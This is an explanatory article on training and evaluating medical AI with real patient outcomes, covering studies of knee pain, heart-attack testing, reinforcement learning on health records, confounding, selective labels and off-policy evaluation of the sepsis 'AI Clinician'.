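Osteoarthritis of the knee wears away the cartilage in the joint. Radiologists grade its severity from an X-ray, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Black patients and patients with low incomes report more pain than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), some people therefore wondered whether something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse.

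In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tested that idea by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, describes the design. The researchers trained the network on data from 2,877 people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it, then tested it on 1,295 others. The main target was the pain patients reported, but the researchers also used expert knowledge by training the network to recognise 19 features that radiologists look for.

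If Black patients hurt more because their knees are worse, the gap in pain should shrink when researchers compare people whose knees are equally bad. Comparing people with the same grade from radiologists removed only 9% of the gap, while comparing people with the same score from the network removed 43%. The results for income and education were similar. Much of the extra pain evidently came from something visible in the knee that the standard grade leaves out, so a network trained to reproduce the grades would have missed it too.

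Which patients were in the training data mattered as well as the choice of target. The network did worse when the researchers removed all the Black patients from it than when they removed the same number of other patients. The same was true when they removed patients with low incomes or less education. Outcome data can correct an expert measure only if it includes the people for whom that measure fails.

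More than half of the gap remained unexplained, though, and the network predicts pain, not the effect of an operation. Physicians use severity grades when they decide who should have a knee replacement. X-rays and pain scores can't show whether a new knee would help patients with a mild grade and a high score from the network.

### Who should be tested for a heart attack?

Every patient in the knee study had a pain score. Outcomes are harder to use when physicians' decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied the decision whether to test an emergency patient for a newly blocked artery in the heart. A missed blockage can kill, but the definitive test involves threading an instrument into the arteries and carries a risk of stroke and kidney failure. If physicians don't test a patient, nobody knows what the test would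 have found.

The 2021 revision of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's working paper covers 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians tested 3% of the patients, and about 15% of those tested were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 facts known when the patient arrived. They then applied it to patients it had not been trained on.

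Many tests were of predictably little use. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost about $90,000 per year of life saved on average, which American health economists would usually consider acceptable, but it cost $1.35 million in the fifth of patients with the lowest predicted risk. With a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, the hospital would have dropped 62% of its tests.

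Physicians also left untested many patients whom the model rated as high-risk. They may have been right, because they could see and talk to the patients. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients in the held-out sample would have found 2,738 blockages, which is an implausible ten times the 266 that physicians found. For some patients, the researchers also had electrocardiograms (ECGs), quick recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which the model had not used. Adding them lowered the predicted risk of every one of the highest-risk untested patients, so the physicians had relevant information that the model lacked.

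Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to decide which patients to look at, and judged from the patients' later health who had been right. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and confirmed heart damage within 30 days. Emergency physicians already use decision rules that recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, so physicians were right not to test most of them, but it was 8.3% in the two highest of ten risk groups.

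In the highest of four risk groups, 27% of patients did not get an ECG, and 4.3% of those patients had a serious event within 30 days. An ECG is cheap and harmless, so anyone suspected of a heart problem should get one, even if they are too frail for treatment. The physicians therefore seem not to have suspected heart problems in the patients who went without one.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the hospital's shifts. Staff tested more on some shifts than on others, and after the researchers adjusted for the hour and the day, which shift a patient arrived on was largely chance. Arriving during a high-testing shift made no difference to health on average, but it did for high-risk patients. The researchers estimate that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the shifts with the most testing would cut deaths within a year by 2.5 percentage points, from 7.7%. This assumes that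 the shift affected their health only through testing, which is plausible but hard to prove.

The same pattern appeared in less detailed data on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. About 53% of tests were poor value, and the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't was at least 18% of the number tested, compared with 61% in the single hospital. In a project description, the National Bureau of Economic Research has since announced a randomised trial of an existing algorithm that helps emergency departments decide whom to test for a heart attack.

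The physicians consistently gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. At the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient who complained of it. Asking more physicians would not have fixed this bias, and a reward model trained on their choices would have learned it. The physicians also seemed to use too few facts. A simple model with 49 variables best matched their decisions, while one with 224 best predicted what the tests found. They did worse than the model because they oversimplified, whereas Dawes and his colleagues had thought that people do worse than formulas because they make things too complicated. The finding is encouraging for anyone who trains large models on long records.

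### Rewarding a language model for its forecasts

Language models can learn from recorded events in much the same way. A developer writes out part of a patient's record as text, asks the model to predict what happened next, and gives it a verifiable reward if the prediction matches the rest of the record.

In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) gave a small language model a dated list of a patient's diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results and asked whether a particular disease would appear in the record within a set period. The model earned a reward for a right answer. It had three billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Two other tasks, calculating scores such as CHA2DS2-VASc from a patient's notes and matching invented patients to clinical trials, did not involve outcomes.

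The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on patients who got the diagnosis and its accuracy on patients who didn't. Guessing scores 50. In the last column, the model imitated worked examples, with reasoning written by a GPT model, before it began learning from rewards.

| Diagnosis to forecast | Small model, untrained | GPT-4o | Rewards only | Worked examples, then rewards |
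|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 45.5 | 63.3 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| High blood fats | 45.8 | 56.1 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| High blood pressure | 48.8 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 54.8 | 70.7 | 81.8 | 80.4 |

After training with the rewards, a model that had been close to guessing beat the much larger GPT-4o on most of these forecasts. The pancreatic cancer result is less impressive than it looks, because so few patients get the disease that even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than true ones. GPT-4o still did better on F1, a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily when a disease is rare, scoring 37.5 against 32.2 for the model in the last column. Training only on forecasts of high blood fats also improved the forecasts of the other three conditions, so what the model learned was not specific to one disease.

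The worked examples gave the model enough knowledge to be right some of the time. This mattered because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if it gets every attempt wrong. The examples also kept the model explaining its verdicts. When trained with rewards alone, it wrote much shorter reasoning, and sometimes little more than the verdict, because the reward depended only on the verdict.

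These forecasts depend on what somebody entered in the record. High blood pressure appears there only if a clinician measured it and wrote it down, so the model is partly predicting what clinicians will look for. Like Wittman's scale for electroshock therapy, these forecasts also don't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

### Survival in one half of the reward

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, used a harder outcome, survival time. Their model, HCC-STAR, reads the notes of a patient with liver cancer, estimates how many months the patient will live and ranks the possible treatments. They trained it on about 28,000 patients from an American cancer registry. The registry holds only a few facts about each patient, so they used a language model to expand those facts into realistic hospital notes. Three senior specialists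 rated 140 of the notes and found nearly all of them believable.

Training rewarded HCC-STAR's survival estimates based on how long patients had lived. In tests on patients from 12 Chinese hospitals, the model correctly identified which of two randomly chosen patients lived longer 74% of the time, compared with 66% to 68% for the staging systems that physicians use. General-purpose models without this training scored 70% to 73%, so most of the advantage over the staging systems didn't require training on outcomes.

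HCC-STAR's treatment rankings were rewarded for agreeing with guidelines, so the model learned about survival from patients' outcomes but about treatment from committees' recommendations. Cui and colleagues kept the two rewards separate during training because they could conflict.

They also estimated how long patients would have survived under the model's advice. If a patient had received the treatment that HCC-STAR recommended, they used the patient's real survival. If not, they used the survival of a randomly chosen patient who had received that treatment. The estimated median was 51 months, compared with 29 and 32 months for two staging systems assessed in the same way. This large difference is unreliable because surgeons mostly operate on patients who are fit enough for surgery. When the model recommends surgery for more patients, the estimate assigns them the survival of these fitter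 patients. The test set for the survival analyses also left out patients who died around the time of an operation. Cui and colleagues call the figure hypothetical and warn about this confounding.

### Grading with the rest of the hospital stay

Many decisions hospital physicians make can't be framed as forecasts with one right answer. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) used later events in grading open-ended answers. They took patients' stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records, and split each stay at a random point, usually near the middle. The model being trained received only the events before the split.

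A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, acted as the judge and received the whole stay. It wrote a question that a clinician could answer from the earlier part, covering a diagnosis, a treatment, a procedure or a decision under uncertainty. It also wrote a reference answer, which had to rest on at least one event after the cut. Then it wrote a rubric for that patient, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. The smaller model answered the question without access to the later events, the reference answer or the rubric, and the judge marked which criteria the answer met. The reward was

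total points of all the criteria met ÷ total points of the positive criteria

with any result below 0 raised to 0. Small extra rewards encouraged the right format.

Suppose a patient was taking vancomycin, an antibiotic that can build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and after the cut the hospital team lowered the dose. The rubric might give 8 points for lowering the dose, 5 for linking this to the patient's kidney tests and 2 for a clear presentation, and subtract 6 for adding another drug that harms the kidneys. A clear answer that lowers the dose without mentioning the kidney tests scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. If it also adds the harmful drug, it scores 4 out of 15, or 27%.

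HealthBench computes its scores in nearly the same way, but its criteria come from physicians' opinions. The judge here could look up what happened to the patient.

Nagar and colleagues published their results in May 2026. On patients held back from training, the final model, CLR-voyance-8B, scored 84.9% on their own test, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI has released stronger models since then. The comparison with the model's own earlier versions is more informative:

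| Model | Score on the CLR-voyance test |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate the reference answers | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the rubric reward | 78.0% |
| The same, merged with the original Qwen3-8B | 84.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.8% |

The untrained model was already within three points of GPT-5. The rubric reward added 2.7 points. Merging, which combines the internal numbers of the trained model with those of the original and can repair general abilities damaged by specialised training, added another 7.0. The merged model couldn't have reached 84.9% without the rubric training, but most of the gain appeared only after merging. Imitating the reference answers made the model worse, apparently because they were short and it learned to write short answers too.

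CLR-voyance-8B's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, against 3,000 for GPT-5. They met 73.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5, and triggered slightly fewer of the negative ones. The largest gap between the two models was in completeness, where CLR-voyance-8B scored 80.9% and GPT-5 59.6%, while GPT-5 did slightly better at communication and following instructions. Nagar and colleagues think the reward pushed the model to list every clinical step. That is likely, although comparing it with GPT-5 doesn't show how much longer its answers became during training.

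Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the reader. Four physicians compared answers without knowing which model had written them. The two orthopaedic surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B to GPT-5 in 86% of cases, and one commented that missing something amounts to negligence. The two family physicians preferred it in 48% of cases. They wanted the answer first and thought ordering every possible test was a poor use of resources. The physicians also noticed that the model sometimes flagged possible heart attacks too readily and recommended aggressive treatment, or proposed new drugs without mentioning the ones the patient was already taking.

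Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. The score on HealthBench rose from 36.4% to 41.5%, and diagnostic accuracy on the DDXPlus benchmark rose from 43.5% to 48.5%. A public hospital has used the system for more than six months to draft notes, which clinicians then edit. This is good evidence that the system is useful, but not that it improves patients' health.

### What does CLR-voyance reward?

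CLR-voyance trains a model to copy clinicians whose patients did well. Nagar and colleagues exclude the records of any patient who died or returned to hospital within two years, then reward the model largely for proposing what the hospital team did next. Survival and recovery affect which records are used, but they don't appear in the reward formula. It is therefore too strong to describe the reward as grounded in outcomes, or even anchored in "true causal outcomes", as the researchers do.

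This is a much weaker use of outcomes than it sounds, because the reward still mostly measures how common a treatment is. Suppose physicians choose at random, giving drug A to 900 of 1,000 similar patients and drug B to the other 100. Of the patients on A, 45% do well, compared with 90% of those on B. After excluding everyone who did badly, the researchers have 405 records of success with A and 90 with B. The exclusion has lowered A's share of the records only from 90% to 82%, so a model that always recommends A will still usually agree with the physicians, even though patients are twice as likely to do well on B.

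To learn that B is better, a model would have to compare the patients who did well with those who did badly, but the second group is missing from the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the neglected heart patients because some of them died or came back with a damaged heart. CLR-voyance's rule would exclude both the patients who died and those who had to return to hospital. It would keep a low-risk patient who had an unnecessary heart test and went home healthy, and the test would count as the right decision. A model trained on that hospital's records under this rule could easily learn to over-test, and it would lose much of the evidence of under-testing.

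The method is better justified for diagnosis, because the later part of the record may contain a scan or laboratory culture that shows what was wrong and can contradict the team's first opinion. But CLR-voyance-8B's lead over GPT-5 was smallest on diagnosis, at 2.7 percentage points, and largest on procedures, at 8.0. Nagar and colleagues explain that the right answer about a procedure depends on what the team did next. The training therefore helped most where the standard was the clinicians' own choice.

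Copying what clinicians do may still be better than copying what they say they prefer. The hospital team had examined the patient, could order more tests and had to deal with the consequences, whereas the physicians who compared answers for ClinAlign had about a minute and no patient to examine. The French trial of ankle X-rays showed how far stated opinions can differ from behaviour. CLR-voyance is best understood as an unusually careful form of expert preference, with some of the worst cases removed.

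### The argument for real treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid think this gap exists across medical AI. They argue that the field neglects real treatment outcomes in both training and testing, and that this keeps it from improving those outcomes. They define a real treatment outcome as what happened to an actual patient, recorded together with the treatment the patient had received. CLR-voyance's data contain both treatments and outcomes, but its reward never relates the two.

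They point out that American physicians typically spend as long in residency, where they see what treatments do to patients, as they spent in medical school. A language model gets the equivalent of medical school but hardly any residency. Many of the models they surveyed learned from real patient data, mostly notes and images, but the data rarely linked a treatment to what happened to the patient afterward.

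Tests of medical AI rarely use patient outcomes either. Kaul and Khurshid started from a systematic review of 4,609 evaluations of language models in clinical medicine. Of these, 789 were nominally about planning or recommending treatment, and 702 of those 789 used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. Only 180 of the 4,609 focused on treatment and were designed for other researchers to reuse as benchmarks, and 16 of those 180 used real outcomes.

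The figure of 16 out of 4,609 slightly overstates the problem, because many of the evaluations cover tasks such as summarising notes, where treatment outcomes hardly apply. But among the 180 reusable treatment benchmarks, the share is still only 9%. Well-known tests follow the same pattern. In a collection of case questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, Kaul and Khurshid found that 56% were about diagnosis and only 18% involved assessing or changing a treatment.

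Some benchmarks test whether models can predict the results of clinical trials, but they were built to make drug development cheaper. One counts a trial as a failure if it recruited too few patients, and another infers missing results from the drug company's share price. A physician choosing between two drugs needs to know which works better, but a successful trial may have compared its drug only with a placebo.

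### Train on records, test on trials

Kaul and Khurshid propose training models mainly on long-term patient records and insurance claims, which cover enormous numbers of people and link treatments to later events. Developers would then test the models mainly by having them predict the results of completed randomised trials. Human opinion would remain the standard for matters such as empathy, and for predictions that lead up to treatment.

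Anticoagulants show why this division is useful. If physicians withhold the drugs from frail patients, a model trained on the records may overestimate their benefit. If the model predicts that a drug will halve the number of deaths and a randomised trial shows a much smaller effect, the developer learns that the model has attributed deaths caused by frailty to the lack of the drug. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not reveal this error.

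Some of the data needed for such training exists. Kaul and Khurshid mention CRITICAL, a free dataset covering about 400,000 intensive care patients before, during and after their stay. Where no trial exists, they suggest imitating one with records held back from training. Researchers would specify the trial they would have liked to run, then find patients in those records who fit its rules. This is a weaker test than a real trial because the patients' physicians chose the treatments.

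Language models learn from published text, which includes trial reports and the guidelines based on them, so a model may recall a trial's result without being able to predict it. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to keep the two kinds of data apart for this reason. For a model trained on much of the internet, the only convincing test may be a trial published after its training ended, and there are far fewer of those.

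Supporters of training models on patient outcomes answer privacy concerns partly by pointing out that medical models already train on sensitive records. That will not reassure anyone who objects to the existing practice. Their stronger argument is that treatment effects concern groups, so developers can use methods that limit what a model reveals about any one person. But these methods also tend to obscure what the data show about patients with rare conditions, who have the most to gain from a model that has learned from more cases than any physician could see.

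Kaul and Khurshid largely concede that medical records are not ready for large-scale training. American law requires electronic records to use standard formats, but two hospitals can use the same format and still mean different things by an entry. Text is easier to get and process, so they ask for a gradual shift over several years. They answer the concern that this would devalue work on diagnosis or note-taking by arguing that a model that understands treatment should do those jobs better. For example, it could remind a physician during a consultation to ask for a fact that the likely treatment depends on.

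The deepest objection is that trials are flawed too. Patients drop out, many trials are too small, and strict entry rules exclude the old and the very ill. Kaul and Khurshid reply that these features are on record, so a model can learn how they affect results and allow for them. This could work where many trials of similar treatments differ in design, but most treatments have only a few trials. Trials also measure average effects, so they could show that a model is right about 70-year-old women with atrial fibrillation in general without showing that it is right about a particular patient.

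## When do recorded outcomes teach the wrong lesson?

When physicians withhold anticoagulants from frail patients, confounding makes the drugs look better than they are. Confounding can also make a helpful drug look harmful, and a model trained on those patient records can reproduce the error.

### How a helpful drug can look deadly

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients with the same infection, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Its physicians give a certain drug mostly to the severely ill patients.

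| Patients | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **248 (24.8%)** | **1,000** | **120 (12%)** |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severity groups. Yet patients who got it died about twice as often as those who didn't, because most of them were already severely ill, a problem called confounding by severity. If a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for each survivor and 0 for each death, and the model has no data on severity, the average reward is 0.752 with the drug and 0.88 without it. Training would push the model to withhold the drug from everyone. At these death rates, 450 of the 2,000 patients would die if nobody got the drug, and 340 if everybody did.

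If the hospital recorded severity, a simple fix is to weight each patient by 1 divided by the chance that a patient like them would get the treatment they got. A severe patient on the drug counts for 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a mild patient on the drug counts for 1/0.2, or 5. The 1,000 treated patients then represent all 2,000, half severe and half mild, and their weighted death rate is 17%. The same calculation gives 22.5% for the untreated patients, so the drug does reduce deaths.

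The weights can't be calculated if nobody recorded severity. More data won't help, because two million similar patients would give the same 24.8% and 12%, only more precisely. Imperfect recording can be nearly as bad. Suppose the chart gives the wrong severity for a fifth of the patients in each group. Among those marked severe, 28.5% of the treated and 22.5% of the untreated die. Among those marked mild, 17.0% of the treated and 7.1% of the untreated die. Adjusting for the charted severity reduces the drug's apparent harm from 12.8 percentage points to 8.0, but the model would still learn to withhold the drug.

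### Low risk because of the treatment

In the 1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care brought their death rate below average. The prediction was right for patients who got that care, but a hospital that used it to send patients with asthma home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

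The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could see the asthma rule in a simpler model, but they couldn't see what similar rules the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built models that show the contribution of each fact in a separate graph, so physicians could find the asthma effect and correct it. This works only if a physician recognises the effect as wrong. Asthma stood out because every physician knows it is bad for the lungs. Physicians would probably miss a distortion that fits what most of them already believe.

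*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking a model's accuracy after a hospital starts to use it may not reveal the problem either. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model to predict survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the patients who don't benefit and turns away those who would.

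In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones were alive after six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of those with fast tumours are alive, so 20 more people have died. Yet the model looks better than before, because the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half, has risen from 60% to 71%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this measure can't fall when a hospital that used to treat everyone starts reserving treatment for patients with good predictions, provided the treatment harms no group.

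This case would be caught by checking whether the model is still *calibrated*, meaning that its percentages match what happens, because it predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20% did. But a useful model fails that check too. If physicians give cholesterol drugs to patients with a high predicted risk and prevent some heart attacks, the predictions will turn out too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that stays calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, and is therefore useless for making decisions. A hospital has to compare how patients fare with and without the model, ideally by assigning its use at random. That takes longer than checking accuracy, and some patients will get the worse kind of care until the result is known.

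### Patients nobody tested

Sometimes the outcome is missing. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the *selective labels* problem in 2017, using the example of bail: if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had the same problem with emergency patients whom physicians had not tested for a blocked artery.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with the same recorded symptoms. Physicians test the 100 who look grey and sweaty, and find 20 blockages. Of the 900 untested patients, 18 also have a blockage. A model trained only on the tested patients will estimate a 20% risk for anyone with these symptoms, but the true risk is 3.8%. If the developer counts everyone untested as healthy, the model will learn a risk of 2% and treat the physicians' 18 misses as correct decisions. CLR-voyance deliberately creates a similar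 gap by leaving out patients who did badly.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's counts of deaths and later heart damage partly fill this gap, but they are less specific than test results because an untested patient can die of something else. The more direct remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whom physicians would have sent home. In this example, that would require about 50 risky tests for each blockage found.

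### When the score measures something else

A complete record can still mislead if the developer picks the wrong thing to count. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs well, but the health system they studied spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

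The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Counting illnesses is also imperfect, because records include only diagnosed conditions and people with poor access to care get fewer diagnoses, but it is still much closer to the programme's purpose than cost is.

Bodily measurements can be even more misleading than bills. After a heart attack, people with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s physicians prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It randomised 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo, after a trial run had shown that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of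 the 743 on placebo.

A model rewarded for a steadier heartbeat would have learned to prescribe these drugs, and a program could have verified every reward. The risk of using a surrogate endpoint like this is that extra beats can predict death even if removing them with a drug doesn't prevent it. Rewarding survival itself avoids this problem, but it requires waiting longer and working out which of many earlier decisions affected the outcome.

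### The AI Clinician

That problem of credit is especially hard in sepsis, where a severe infection causes organs to fail. In the worst cases blood pressure collapses, which is called septic shock. Physicians give intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and physicians may change the doses many times over several days. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn the best sequence of doses from patient records.

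The researchers used 17,083 intensive care admissions to a Boston hospital and set aside a fifth of them for choosing among models. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A program sorted the steps into 750 groups, called states, in which patients' conditions were similar. Each of the 25 possible actions at a step combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards.

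For each state and action, the program counted how often patients had moved on to every other state. It could then work backwards from survival and death to find the value of each action:

value of an action = sum over next states of [probability of that state × (reward on reaching it + 0.99 × value of the best action there)]

The AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest value in the patient's current state. That value includes no reward for good blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended this omission in a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They cited trials in which treatments aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival.

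They tested the system on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians had given. Physicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the system would have given them 30% of the time. The estimated value of its recommendations was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the physicians' decisions. Taken literally, 84.5 means that roughly 8% of patients would have died, about half the 16.4% who did. That would be very surprising in a field where new treatments had failed for a decade or more, so how they calculated the estimate matters.

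### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

No hospital had used the AI Clinician, so Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate its results from patients whom physicians had treated in their own way. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose physicians happened to do what the AI would have done:

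weight of a patient = product over all steps of (chance that the AI takes the recorded action ÷ chance that physicians take it)

estimated value = sum of (weight × patient's result) ÷ sum of weights

When there is only one decision, this is the same calculation that corrected the drug table. For the policy "give everyone the drug", the weights are 1.25 for severe patients who got it, 5 for mild patients who got it and 0 for everyone else, and the estimated death rate is 17%.

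Over many steps, though, the weights multiply. A patient followed for 72 hours has 18 steps. Suppose that at each step physicians choose the AI's preferred action half the time and one other action the other half. For scoring, Komorowski and colleagues had the AI take its preferred action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions, because otherwise one disagreement would have reduced a patient's weight to zero. A patient whose physicians agreed with the AI at all 18 steps then has a weight of (0.99/0.5)¹⁸, or about 219,000. If they disagreed once, the weight is about 92. One patient with full agreement therefore counts as much as nearly 2,400 patients whose physicians disagreed once.

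Perfect matches are also extremely rare. At this rate, only about one patient in 262,000 would match, and the test database contained less than a third that many patients. Many real stays were shorter, and agreement varied with the patient's condition, so the true figures are less extreme. But the estimate can still depend on a handful of patients, and whether one of them lived or died can change it a lot. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which describes a successor system, limits each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰. This makes the estimate more stable but also biases it.

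The weights correct only for facts that define the states. If physicians give more vasopressor to patients who look worse than their numbers, the drug table's problem recurs at every step. The same doubt applies to the other evidence for the AI Clinician, that patients whose doses were closest to its advice died least often. Patients who got much more than it advised may have been the ones whose shock wasn't responding to treatment.

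### Giving no drugs at all

In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors often scored better than the physicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the evaluation method, when scoring that policy, discards patients who received either treatment, so it had judged the policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the same effect couldn't explain their system's score, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than physicians gave.

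The reply explains the strange result but concedes the main point, that this method can give a terrible policy a high score. The AI Clinician's recommendations differ from giving nothing, but its score also comes mostly from patients whose physicians agreed with it, and these patients may have been easier to treat in ways the 48 facts don't capture. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a related point about policies that withhold treatment only from critically ill patients. Physicians hardly ever do that, so the patients who would reveal the harm get almost no weight. Its researchers chose not to use off-policy evaluation for sepsis.

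The system may also favour rare actions because of chance. *How Consistent are Clinicians* (2024) reports a 2019 criticism that the usual treatments for the sickest patients have reliably poor results, while a rare treatment can look excellent because so few people had it. Suppose that a fifth of patients in a given clinical state die whatever the treatment, and that physicians have tried each of five rare actions on five patients. There is an 86% chance that at least one of these actions has no deaths. A program that looks for the highest value will tend to pick such an action.

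Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding any transition between states that occurred fewer than five times, which may not be enough. They also reported that physicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, physicians had taken it less often. The team built 500 versions of the system and kept the one with the best cautious estimate. This method tends to select versions that scored well by chance, although the second database provided a fresh test. When the team varied the estimate of what physicians normally do, the AI was clearly ahead in only 66.4% of cases.

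None of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was bad. Komorowski and colleagues said the system was far from ready for use on patients and needed prospective testing.

### Vasopressin

Later work has studied easier decisions with more careful checks. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) considered only when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They trained a model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients elsewhere. The model's reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function and other short-term measurements.

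The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients, compared with 31% for physicians, and would have started it when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule. The importance-weighted score also favoured the rule overall, by 31 points with a plausible range of 15 to 52. Among the 628 patients held back from the original hospitals, the range was −48 to 129, because this method is very imprecise with only a few hundred patients.

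Kalimouttou and colleagues then asked how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away the result. This is a *sensitivity analysis*, and their measure, the E-value, has a simple formula:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

R is the relative risk, or 1 divided by the relative risk if that is below 1. Death was common in these patients, so the square root of the odds ratio, 0.90, approximates the relative risk. R is then 1.11 and E is 1.46. An unrecorded factor linked to both death and care matching the rule, each by a risk ratio of about 1.46, could account for the whole benefit. Those links are weak compared with the ones in the drug table, where severity makes treatment four times as likely and death among untreated patients eight times as likely. The records did not include where the infection was or how quickly physicians brought it under control, and either could plausibly have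 links as strong as 1.46.

They also ran tests that should find no effect, such as whether following the rule changed whether patients died in odd or even hours, and found no clear effect. But the link with survival was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight, so the result needs to be tested in a trial.

*Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (Quotidiano Sanità, October 2026) reported that a study of 3,959 patients with septic shock at 13 American hospitals had found no benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. The study is probably the VASSPR trial, which randomises groups of patients to a lower or higher threshold for adding the drug and later switches each group to the other threshold, according to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*. The match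 isn't certain, because a copy of the registry entry, BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists only 2,050 participants.

A study comparing early with late vasopressin doesn't directly test the learned rule, which also depends on organ failure, blood lactate and the time since shock began. Simple thresholds did worse than the rule in Kalimouttou and colleagues' data, so its supporters could object that the study tested the wrong thing. But the rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so it mostly amounts to advice to start the drug, and to start it sooner. If that advice were as beneficial as it appeared in the records, a study of nearly 4,000 patients would probably have found some benefit.

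### Less fluid, same result

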